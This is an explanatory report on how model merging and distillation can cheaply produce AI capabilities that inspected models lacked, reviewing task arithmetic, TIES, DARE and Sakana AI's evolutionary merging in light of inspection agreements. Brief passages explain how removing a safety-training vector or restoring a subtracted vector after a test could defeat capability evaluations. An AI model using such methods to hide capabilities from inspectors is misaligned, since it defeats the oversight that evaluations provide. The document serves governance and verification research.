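# Model merging and distillation as cheap routes to AI capabilities that no inspected model had

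## What a model inspection shows, and how merging and distillation get around it

Model merging and distillation both make a new AI model from existing ones. Merging combines the numerical weights of two or more models into one model, and distillation trains one model on text written by another. Both cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a model from scratch, which is much of their appeal to developers but also makes them a problem for AI governance. Some proposals for international limits on AI would have inspectors test models for dangerous capabilities, but a test covers only the model inspected. Someone can later merge or distil existing models into a new one, which may have a skill that the tests did not find.

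Most of the evidence comes from harmless skills, such as solving mathematics problems in Japanese. It is reasonable to guess that some prohibited skills, such as those used in weapons design, would combine or carry over in the same way, but the mathematics experiments did not test this.

### How developers make and remake a model

A language model is a very large formula containing numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does. Mistral 7B, for example, is a file of about seven billion weights. Anyone who has such a file can run the model and change it. Some developers let the public download their models' weights, and these models are called "open-weight".

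Models are trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, produces a base model, from which developers make later versions. Many specialised chatbots, for example, are based on Meta's Llama 3. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. A hospital might fine-tune Llama 3 on medical questions and answers.

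Model merging makes a new model by combining the weights or layers of existing models, without any training of this step-by-step kind. A developer might take one version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on Japanese and another fine-tuned on mathematics, and average the two files number by number. The models that go into a merge are its source models. In the simplest recipe, with θ₁ and θ₂ standing for the two complete lists of weights, the merged model is

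θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

where α is a mixing proportion between 0 and 1. Another recipe uses a task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base model. Adding the mathematics task vector to the Japanese model also gives a merge. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast merging with an ensemble, which runs several models side by side and pools their answers. A merged model costs no more to run than one of its source models, and the result is an ordinary file of the ordinary size.

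It is not obvious that averaging billions of numbers should give anything but rubbish, and for two models trained separately it usually does give rubbish. The internal units of a network can stand in any order without changing what the network does. A single layer of ten units already has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, so averaging two unrelated networks blends each unit with a stranger. Models fine-tuned from one base escape this, because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little and leaves the units in their places. Song and Zheng describe the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights. Versions of one base tend to lie in the same basin, and the straight line between them stays low. Their bound for a half-and-half merge is

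loss(average) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K measures how sharply the slope of the landscape can change and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two models. The closer the source models, the less a merge can damage them. The bound puts a ceiling on how much worse the merged model can be and none on how much better, so whether a merge can do something that no source model could is a matter for experiment.

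Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. For example, a developer might give a large model thousands of mathematics problems, keep its worked answers and fine-tune a small model on them. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the outputs include reasoning traces, the step-by-step working it writes before its answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a family of small models this way on the output of its own DeepSeek-R1. Distillation requires only the teacher's text, which a paying customer of a hosted model receives, so the developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or a student built on the same base model.

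### What a passed test covers

Suppose an agreement forbids models with some capability, and an inspector tests models M₁ to Mₙ, which all pass. Each test is a snapshot inspection, which measures what a model can do with one fixed set of weights. The results don't apply to a new model that somebody computes from those weights the next day, which may take minutes on a machine that no monitoring agreement would cover.

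An inspector who also tests combinations of the models can cover only a sample of the possible merges. Ten models with a common base form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group's mixing proportions can vary continuously and differ from layer to layer. A merge may also combine a model on the inspector's list with an unlisted one from a public website.

Part of this difficulty predates the interest in merging. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) examines post-training enhancements, which are any improvements made to a model after pre-training. It concludes that a safety evaluation may need to consider what later enhancements could unlock as well as what the model can do now. Companies have been slow to write this into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published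 safety policies, gave one developer 25 percent for its account of how enhancements enter its capability assessments, partly because the developer did not state the size of its safety buffer. A company with a safety buffer treats a model as dangerous somewhat before its test results reach the danger threshold. This is sensible for one model that improves by a predictable amount, but it suits merging less well because the size of the gain depends on the other source model, which the tester may never have seen.

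Work on international verification has mostly dealt with a different kind of cheating, in which a country might show inspectors a weak model and use a strong one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes the authenticity of model evaluations among its three example goals. It proposes running the test in a Trusted Execution Environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and checking there that the weights under test match the weights in use. If this worked, it would prevent the swap. But it would also tie the result more firmly to one set of weights, and the result would not cover a merge of two authentic, honestly tested models. The paper focuses on pre-training and acknowledges that future agreements may have to deal with post-training too.

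### Two senses of "no inspected model had it"

A merged model can have a skill that none of its source models had. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged a model that read Japanese well but was poor at mathematics with one that had the opposite strengths, and the result could solve mathematics problems written in Japanese. An inspector looking for that combined skill could have tested both source models correctly and still had no warning. An agreement that banned a combination of abilities but allowed each one alone could have the same problem.

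A source model that fails a test may still have the skill, because models often have abilities that they don't show by default. Bringing these out with better prompts or a little fine-tuning is called elicitation. A low score before a merge and a high score after it therefore don't show whether the merge created the skill or only elicited it. If the merge only elicited it, a more thorough test of the source model would have found it, so the remedy is better testing. But no test of a source model alone could have measured a skill that arose from the combination, and the inspector would have to test merges or control who can make them.

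Distillation is different, because the teacher has the skill from the start. An inspector who tested the teacher properly would have found it. So there is a gap only under particular conditions:

- nobody inspected the teacher, perhaps because its developer never released it;
- the teacher belongs to a country or company outside the agreement;
- the agreement allows the teacher to have the skill, for instance in a licensed laboratory;
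- the public can reach the teacher only through safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and the inspector approved the model and its safeguards together.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. The student is a file with no filters around it, but its training text had to pass through the teacher's filters. Those filters let through worked solutions to mathematics problems but should block instructions for making a weapon. Successful distillation of mathematics is therefore fair evidence that general reasoning ability would transfer, but weak evidence that a prohibited skill would. Where none of the four conditions holds, distillation from a single teacher gives an inspector little reason to worry. A student of several teachers could in principle combine their skills, which raises the same problem as merging.

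### How much computation counts as cheap

The usual unit for training costs is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For large language models that use all their weights on every token, the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the approximation

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six has a simple origin. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which gives two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again, which gives the other four. A model that is only writing text skips the adjustment, so

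computation for generating text ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens of text takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that peak achieved. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent with either method, and the differences at issue here are far larger.

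The model to be improved is that 3.8-billion-parameter model. The other rows below use invented but ordinary numbers. In the distillation row, a 100-billion-parameter teacher generates 100 million tokens, and the small model trains on them once. In the search row, a developer tries a thousand merges and tests each on a thousand questions, with answers of 500 tokens.

| Step | Computation (FLOP) | Share of the original training |
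|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.5 × 10²² | 100% |
| Distillation, including the teacher's writing | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.03% |
| Search through 1,000 merges | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.005% |
| One merge of two such models | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | less than a trillionth |

Generating the teacher's text takes about nine tenths of the computation used in distillation. A single merge takes negligible computation, and nearly all the work is in finding a good recipe. These figures are consistent with *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. "Cheap" will therefore mean taking less than 1 percent of the computation used to pre-train the base model, not counting the training of the source models and the teacher, which somebody else has usually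 paid for already. Few organisations can afford to pre-train a leading model, but a great many can afford the methods in the lower rows of the table.

Merging and distillation need little computation, which also matters for rules that use a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which the rule applies). The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure as the best available stand-in for capability, since developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it. They also warn that the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened, partly because developers train models on text from other models.

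### Whether any inspection agreement is in force

No international agreement that provides for inspections of what AI models can do appears to be in force as of early December 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Its account of the two governments' statements contains nothing about inspections. In November, their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published the same month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write that verification between the two countries still needs more research and testing before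 anyone can settle on practical arrangements.

In the United States, six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. It calls for an independent outside auditor to check each company's controls. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

The European Union has gone further, though through a law that binds companies rather than an agreement for countries to inspect one another. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines. Under Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, its AI Office may evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and request access to it, including source code. The wording is singular, so the power applies to one model at a time. The AI Office made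 its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, and these were for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

If no inspection agreement exists, there are no violations to study, so evidence on how merging and distillation could affect a future agreement has to come from experiments and released models. American companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission, but that dispute is about access to the teacher models and involves no inspected limit on capabilities.

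## Task arithmetic: adding and subtracting skills in a model's weights

Researchers had averaged the weights of related models for several years, usually to improve a model at a task it could already do. In December 2022, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the task vector, which is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They added task vectors to other models, subtracted them and combined them with each other. Many later merging methods are based on task vectors.

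In symbols, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

where θ_pre stands for the base model's weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned model's. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.20 to 0.25, the entry for that weight is 0.05. To apply the vector to a model with weights θ, a developer computes

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ is a single number that sets how far to go. Adding τ to the base model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and λ = 0.5 stops halfway. Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in small steps and kept whichever did best on examples they had set aside (later developers automated this search). Each trial needs only one addition and one test.

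### Addition

The main experiments used CLIP, an image model from OpenAI that matches pictures to written labels. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. They then merged the copies by adding their task vectors together. Models merged from two copies kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the accuracy each copy had on its own task, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2 percent.

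A single model fine-tuned on all eight datasets at once reached 99.4 percent, so addition loses some accuracy. But addition requires only the finished model files, while joint training requires all the data and a new training run whenever someone adds a task.

The files can also come from strangers. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of T5, a Google text model, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing model weights. Other people had fine-tuned them for tasks such as summarising news and answering exam questions. When two of these versions were merged, the result kept 96.7 percent of the fine-tuned models' performance on average, and some merged models performed better than the originals. So a model can be merged without its developer having planned for it or knowing about it.

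Most arbitrary combinations seem to do very little, though. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned T5 on four language tasks and tried adding each of 427 public task vectors to the fine-tuned models. Even with the best vector for each task, the average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

This kind of addition is the operation least likely to surprise an inspector. The merged model does roughly what its source models did, in a single file and slightly worse. An inspector who had tested all the source models could have predicted nearly everything about the merged model except that someone would combine their skills.

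### Negation

Subtracting a task vector makes a model worse at that task. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted each of the eight vectors in turn from the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Average accuracy on the targeted task fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image recognition test used as a control, fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left accuracy on the targeted task at 60.9 percent, which shows that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

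They tried the same thing on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments, after which 57 percent of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The effect was weaker in the smallest GPT-2, where the share fell from 3.7 to 2.5 percent.

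Subtraction is less precise when skills are related. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first Harry Potter book and subtracted the resulting vector from a model that had learned three novels. The model's score for reproducing that book fell by 37 percent, compared with 35 percent for the second Harry Potter book and 15 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*.

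Safety training is also a form of fine-tuning, so subtraction could in principle remove the restraint it gives a model, although these experiments did not test that.

Subtracting a task vector is also reversible. A developer who keeps the vector can add it back after a test and recover the original weights, apart from rounding error. A low test score would then be poor evidence of what the restored model can do.

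### Analogy

Analogy is the operation that matters most here, because it reaches a task that nobody trained any of the source models to do. If task A is to task B as task C is to task D, then a developer can estimate the missing vector from the other three:

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

Suppose someone wants a model that can judge whether a Yelp review is positive or negative, but has such labels only for Amazon reviews. Ilharco and colleagues made three task vectors. One came from fine-tuning on the labelled Amazon reviews. The other two came from training on the plain text of Yelp reviews and of Amazon reviews, without labels. The estimate is then

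τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + [τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)]

The bracket stands for whatever distinguishes the language of Yelp reviews from that of Amazon reviews. The experiment also ran in the other direction, with Amazon as the target. These are the accuracies in percent for three sizes of T5:

| Target and model | Fine-tuned on the other site's labels | Analogy, no target labels | Fine-tuned on the target's labels |
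|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, small | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| Yelp, base | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Yelp, large | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Amazon, small | 87.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Amazon, base | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Amazon, large | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

The analogy helped in every case and closed between a fifth and four fifths of the gap to a model trained on the right labels. But the gaps were small to begin with, so an inspector who tried the Amazon model on Yelp reviews would have seen almost all of the skill.

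In a second experiment, the researchers collected 50 pictures each of kings, queens, men and women. For each category, they fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP to label the pictures "something", a word it had never associated with such pictures. Combining the queen, man and woman vectors raised the largest model's accuracy on kings from 0 to 100 percent. No source model had trained on the king pictures. However, CLIP had seen many kings during pre-training and scored zero only because the label was new. The merge probably attached a name to a category that the base model could already distinguish, which is closer to elicitation than to a new skill.

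The researchers also estimated a vector for sketches of one group of objects, using the vectors for photographs of that group and for photographs and sketches of another group. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the base model, about as much as collecting a hundred labelled examples would have. So analogy works without any data for the target task, but the skills it has added in these experiments are similar to ones the models already had.

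### Interference, TIES and DARE

Adding vectors loses accuracy because they interfere with each other. Imagine a model with only two weights. Fine-tuning on task A changes them by τ_A = (0.5, 0.3), and fine-tuning on task B changes them by τ_B = (0.1, −0.4). Task A depends mainly on the first weight and task B mainly on the second. Plain addition gives

τ_A + τ_B = (0.6, −0.1)

The sum keeps A's main change but shrinks B's from −0.4 to −0.1, because A's vector adds 0.3 to the same weight, a change A hardly needed. If the developer first trims each vector to its largest entry, the vectors become (0.5, 0) and (0, −0.4), and their sum, (0.5, −0.4), keeps both main changes in full.

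Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, turned this into a method. They found that a typical task vector contains mostly changes that its own task can do without. Across eleven tasks, keeping the largest 20 percent of the entries and resetting the rest to zero gave about the same performance as keeping everything. TIES has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector to its largest entries.
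2. For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes across all the models, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign, ignoring zeros, and add the result to the base model with a scaling factor λ.

The last two steps deal with conflicts that remain after trimming. Suppose three models change the same weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4. The positive changes total 0.8 and the negative 0.4, so TIES drops the −0.4 and averages the other two, which gives +0.4. A plain average would have given about +0.13, which is smaller than any of the three original changes. TIES doesn't reconcile the conflicting changes, because the third model's change to this weight is lost.

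When Yadav and colleagues flipped the signs of the largest entries, performance collapsed, while flipping the small ones made little difference. On a merge of seven language tasks with the large T5, TIES raised the average score from 73.3 under plain addition to 76.9, still well below the separate specialists' average of 88.8. In another set of models, a merge that used the correct signs, taken from a jointly trained model, scored 72.0, against 73.1 for joint training. That suggests wrong signs cause most of the loss from merging, though a developer who could do the joint training would have no need to merge.

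"TIES-Merging" also reports a result that bears directly on inspection, from testing a merge of models fine-tuned on seven tasks on six other tasks that had played no part in the fine-tuning. The large T5 base model scored 27.6 on these six, a merge by plain addition 32.3 and a TIES merge 40.4. This is a bigger gain on untrained tasks than the sentiment analogies gave. But the comparison is with the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a single one of the seven specialists would have achieved.

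DARE takes a cruder approach to the same problem. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, delete most of a task vector's entries at random and enlarge the rest to compensate. With a deletion rate p, they multiply each surviving entry by 1/(1 − p). For an original change δ, the average result is

(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = δ

If p is 0.9, nine in ten entries become zero and the rest grow tenfold. Each unit in a large network adds up the effects of many weights, so the random errors this introduces largely cancel. If a developer thins two vectors this way before adding them, both keep their entry for a given weight only one time in a hundred, so they seldom interfere with each other.

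Yu and colleagues found that they could remove 90 percent of the changes fine-tuning had made to a model's weights with little effect on performance, whether the model was fine-tuned for chat, mathematics or programming. They could remove 99 percent from a mathematics model with 70 billion weights, but not from its versions with 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

The DARE paper reports mixed results from merging. One merge combined a chat model and a mathematics model, both fine-tuned from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chat model scored 2.2 percent, the mathematics model 64.2 percent and the merge 66.3 percent. The merge slightly outperformed both source models, but DARE didn't cause the gain, because plain addition without it scored the same. Adding a programming model to the merge lowered the mathematics score to 56.5 percent. A merge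 of only the mathematics and programming models solved 10 percent of the problems on a programming test, while the programming model alone solved 24 percent. The paper attributes this partly to the programming model's poor fine-tuning.

The TIES merge of the chat and mathematics models scored 15.8 percent on GSM8K, or 36.2 percent when TIES was combined with DARE, both far below plain addition. Neither TIES nor DARE is reliably better than plain addition, so a developer has to try several methods. *SimMerge*, a 2026 paper on choosing between merge methods, still includes a sign rule modelled on TIES among its options.

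Yu and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has. They point out that the changes it makes to the weights are tiny and mostly dispensable, whereas deleting even a tenth of a model's complete weights ruins it. If they are right, an inspector could find much of what a merge might produce by thoroughly eliciting the base model's abilities. But the evidence is indirect, because a small change to the weights could still add something new, and deleting a tenth of all the weights would damage a skill whether the base model already had it or fine-tuning added it.

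### Why adding weights works at all

The shared base model explains why a merge doesn't produce rubbish, but not why the skills of both source models survive.

Ilharco and colleagues suggested that different tasks change the weights in unrelated directions. They measured the angles between their task vectors and found that most were close to right angles. The exceptions were pairs of similar tasks, such as the two that used satellite photographs. If two vectors are at right angles, adding one does not move the model forwards or backwards along the other.

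This can't be the whole explanation, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. And a right angle means only that agreements and conflicts balance out over all the weights, so two vectors at right angles may still conflict at many individual weights, as TIES assumes.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside the merged models. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its features. For models with a common base, they found that averaging the weights roughly averages the features at every layer:

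features(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ α · features(θ₁) + (1 − α) · features(θ₂)

A merged model therefore behaves somewhat like an ensemble, in which the source models run side by side with their results pooled. This fits Ilharco and colleagues' finding that the accuracy of a merge of two models closely tracked the accuracy of an ensemble of the same two (a correlation of 0.99).

The obvious explanation for this would be that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds to them in a straight line. Doubling a change would double its effect, and the effects of two task vectors would simply add up. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this by replacing CLIP with its straight-line approximation around the base model:

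f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where f is the model's output for an input x, θ₀ is the base model's weights and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If the straight-line account were right, the approximation should have done as well as the real model. It did much worse. The average accuracy of an eight-task merge fell from 71.4 to 57.1 percent in the smallest CLIP model and from 85.1 to 75.2 percent in the largest.

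The researchers argue that task arithmetic needs only a weaker property, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task vector changes the model's output on its own task's inputs without changing the output on any others. That change need not be linear. In their measurements, the property held well close to the base model but broke down when the scaling factors rose above 1. It seems to come from pre-training. When they fine-tuned randomly initialized networks, the specialists in the smallest model averaged 48.5 percent, but their merge scored 5.5 percent, about the same as an untrained network.

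The definition assumes that the tasks share no inputs. A merged model that met it perfectly would handle a traffic sign exactly as the traffic-sign specialist does, and anything outside the eight tasks exactly as the base model does, so it would have every source model's skill and no new ones. A mathematics problem in Japanese is an input for both the Japanese model and the mathematics model, so the theory doesn't predict how a merged model would handle it.

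Li and colleagues went a step further and proved when task vectors carry over to a new task, for a very simplified model. It is a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a single layer, and it sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has a characteristic pattern, which is a direction in the space of inputs. For two tasks with patterns μ₁ and μ₂, let α be the overlap μ₁ · μ₂, which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers add the vector for task 1 in full and the vector for task 2 with weight λ. The merge then does well on both tasks if

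α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α + β

where β is a small error term, and λ must not be so large that the errors build up. So addition works for unrelated tasks (α = 0) and for tasks that support each other (α > 0). For contradictory tasks (α < 0) they found no suitable λ.

For a new task, let γᵢ be the overlap between its pattern and that of known task i, with the known patterns at right angles to each other. A merge with weights λᵢ succeeds on the new task if at least one overlap is not zero and

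Σ λᵢγᵢ ≥ 1 + c, Σ λᵢγᵢ² ≥ 1 + c, |λᵢ|β ≤ c

for some c between 0 and 1. Suppose the new task has an overlap of 0.6 with each of two known tasks. With both weights set to 1.5, the sums are 1.8 and 1.08, so the conditions hold for c = 0.05 if β is small enough. The new pattern may also contain a part that no known task shares. But if it has nothing in common with any known task, the theorem offers no way to reach it.

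In an experiment that illustrates this, models had to tell odd digits from even ones in datasets where colour was a helpful clue. Most odd digits were red in one source dataset and green in the other. In the target dataset, most were red. One source model scored 88.1 percent on the target and the other scored 45.1 percent. The best merge added the first model's vector and subtracted part of the second's. It scored 91.7 percent, close to the 92.2 percent of a model trained on the target itself. So a merge can beat all of its source models at a task that none of them trained on, and the theory gives some idea of when. But the theorem covers only one layer and two classes, so it isn't a reliable way to predict what merges of a large language model can do.

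### When it fails

Contradictory tasks can also make merges fail in practice. When Li and colleagues merged two digit models that had learned opposite colour clues, accuracy fell to 79.5 percent on one task and 62.5 percent on the other, where guessing would give 50 percent. Merging more tasks also makes failure more likely, because each extra vector adds sign conflicts. Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning with large steps harmed merged models more than it harmed the specialists.

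The most important condition is a shared base. Task vectors need models with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and weights, and Ilharco and colleagues used models from the same starting point in all their experiments. A common ancestor may not be enough. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. Yu and colleagues took a programming model made from Code Llama and computed its task vector from Llama 2. The weight changes often exceeded 0.01, whereas they were usually smaller than 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama. Deleting a tenth of the larger changes with DARE cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4 percent to zero.

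An inspector could use this condition to narrow the search by grouping models by their base and looking for dangerous combinations within each group. But the groups can be very large. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face that came from a single version of BERT, an early Google language model. Searching within groups may also miss dangerous combinations across them. Song and Zheng describe methods that can make some separately trained networks mergeable by reordering the units of one to match those of the other before averaging.

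## Evolutionary merging: a Japanese mathematics model made from models that could not do the task

The theory of task arithmetic does not predict how a merged model will handle a mathematics problem in Japanese. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI tested this in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the merge settings. The algorithm produces a batch of candidate merges, tests them all and bases the next batch on the best ones.

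### The source models and the test

All three source models are fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. Shisa Gamma 7B is a general Japanese model, while WizardMath 7B and Abel 7B are mathematics models that work in English.

The test was the Japanese part of MGSM, 250 problems translated from the school mathematics set GSM8K. An answer counted only if its final number was correct and a language-identification program classified its working as Japanese, so a correct solution in English got no credit.

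The researchers kept the 250 problems for the final test and translated another 1,069 GSM8K problems into Japanese for the search. They took these from GSM8K's test set because the mathematics models had already trained on its training set.

### Searching over weights

The first search used TIES together with DARE. Each source model had two settings: a coefficient that scales its task vector, and a density, which is the share of the vector's entries that remain after deletion. With three source models, the recipe for merging them into a seven-billion-weight model had six numbers. The researchers also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but this brought no notable improvement.

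They chose the six numbers with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems where one can score a guess but can't calculate how to improve it. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of candidates at random around a central guess. For n settings, Akiba and colleagues used 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ candidates, which is 9 when n is 6.
2. Build the merged model for each candidate and score it on the 1,069 problems.
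3. Move the central guess towards the better candidates, and widen the spread in the directions that have led to improvement.

After 1,000 trials, the researchers kept the candidate with the highest score. Its three coefficients were similar in size and added up to nearly 2. In a plain average they would add up to 1, so the best merge amplified the changes from fine-tuning. The Japanese model had by far the highest density. Akiba and colleagues suggest this is because its developers started from a version of Mistral 7B already trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, so a merge could discard fewer of its changes. Yu and colleagues had similar trouble deleting changes from a model made from Code Llama.

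### Searching over the order of layers

The second search changed the route that text takes through the layers, without changing any weights. The researchers laid out the 64 layers of two 32-layer models in order, used that sequence three times in a row to get 192 slots, and let the algorithm switch each slot on or off. That allows 2¹⁹² routes, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, of which the search tried 12,800.

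A layer tends to produce nonsense when its input comes from a layer it wasn't trained to follow, so the algorithm also chose a scaling factor for each jump from one layer to another. In the best route, nearly all of one model's layers came first, followed by a mixture of layers from both. Removing the scaling factors reduced performance by more than 20 percent.

Stacking layers doesn't in principle require a common base model, so an inspector who grouped models by their base could miss such a merge. But Akiba and colleagues warn that their scaling method fails if one model has been fine-tuned much more than the other. All their own pairs also shared a base.

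### Results and controls

The table gives scores on the 250 problems and on a set of nine general tests of Japanese.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (source) | 7 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (source) | 7 | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (source) | 7 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Weight search, all three sources | 7 | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Layer search, Abel and Shisa Gamma | 10 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
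| Both searches combined | 10 | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| TIES with untuned settings | 7 | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| TIES and DARE with untuned settings | 7 | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Layer stacking by a standard recipe | 9 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| Best fine-tuned source (WizardMath) | 7 | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The weight search gave a model that solved 52.0 percent of the problems, against 30.0 percent for the best source model. GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model of the time, scored 50.4 percent. Much of the improvement over the source models came from the search. Three merges of the same models used settings from a popular guide instead, and two of them did worse than every source model.

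To compare merging with ordinary training, the researchers fine-tuned each source model on the 1,069 problems that had guided the search. The best of these fine-tuned models scored 43.2 percent, but its general Japanese got worse. The merged model beat all its source models in general Japanese too. One of the nine general tests is mathematical, but without it the merged model still averages about 73.1 and Shisa Gamma 70.6.

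With only 250 problems, chance matters. The standard error of a score p is

√(p(1 − p)/250)

which is about 3 points for scores near 50 percent. The merge's lead of 22 points over Abel is far too large to be luck. Its lead of 8.8 points over the best fine-tuned model is about two standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real. Combining the two searches added 3.2 points, or eight problems, which could easily be chance.

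The main result held up in variations. When the researchers replaced WizardMath with a mathematics model under a more permissive licence, the merge scored 52.4 percent. Merging a Japanese model and a mathematics model made from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 produced a model that scored 31.2 percent, compared with 13.2 and 8.0 percent for the source models. Careless selection of source models did limited harm. In a slightly modified search, adding eight irrelevant models, such as a biomedical one and a German one, lowered the score from 50.0 to 40.8 percent.

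### What the search cost

Akiba and colleagues give no total for computation, but the formula for generating text allows an estimate. If an answer takes about 300 tokens, and one ignores the cost of reading the questions, the weight search took roughly

2 × (7 × 10⁹ weights) × (300 tokens) × (1,069 problems) × (1,000 trials) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Training Shisa Gamma's predecessor on 100 billion tokens of Japanese took roughly

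6 × (7 × 10⁹ weights) × (10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The search therefore took about a thousandth as much computation as the Japanese training it reused, not counting the much larger amount used to pre-train Mistral 7B. The layer search took more. On the same assumptions, testing 12,800 candidates of about 10 billion weights on 200 problems each took roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still less than half a percent of the computation used for the Japanese training.

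*MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) independently estimates that the weight search takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 62 days on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. A company with a few dozen such cards could finish in days.

### Was the capability new?

Akiba and colleagues describe the merge as having "emergent capabilities" because it solved problems that none of the three source models solved. Their problem-by-problem comparison shows this, for instance among problems 20 to 30. The total scores alone could not have shown it, because if no two source models had solved the same problem, together they would have solved 58 percent of the test, more than the merge did.

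The source models already had the separate abilities that the task required. WizardMath scores 83.2 percent on GSM8K in English, and Shisa Gamma reads and writes Japanese well, but no source model reliably used the two abilities together. Akiba and colleagues examined a layer merge of the 13-billion-weight models and found two main kinds of problem that the merge solved and its mathematics source had not. In some, the source model had misunderstood the Japanese or reasoned badly. In others, it had reasoned correctly but in English. Those failures were less serious than they appear from the scores, because a translation program could have fixed them.

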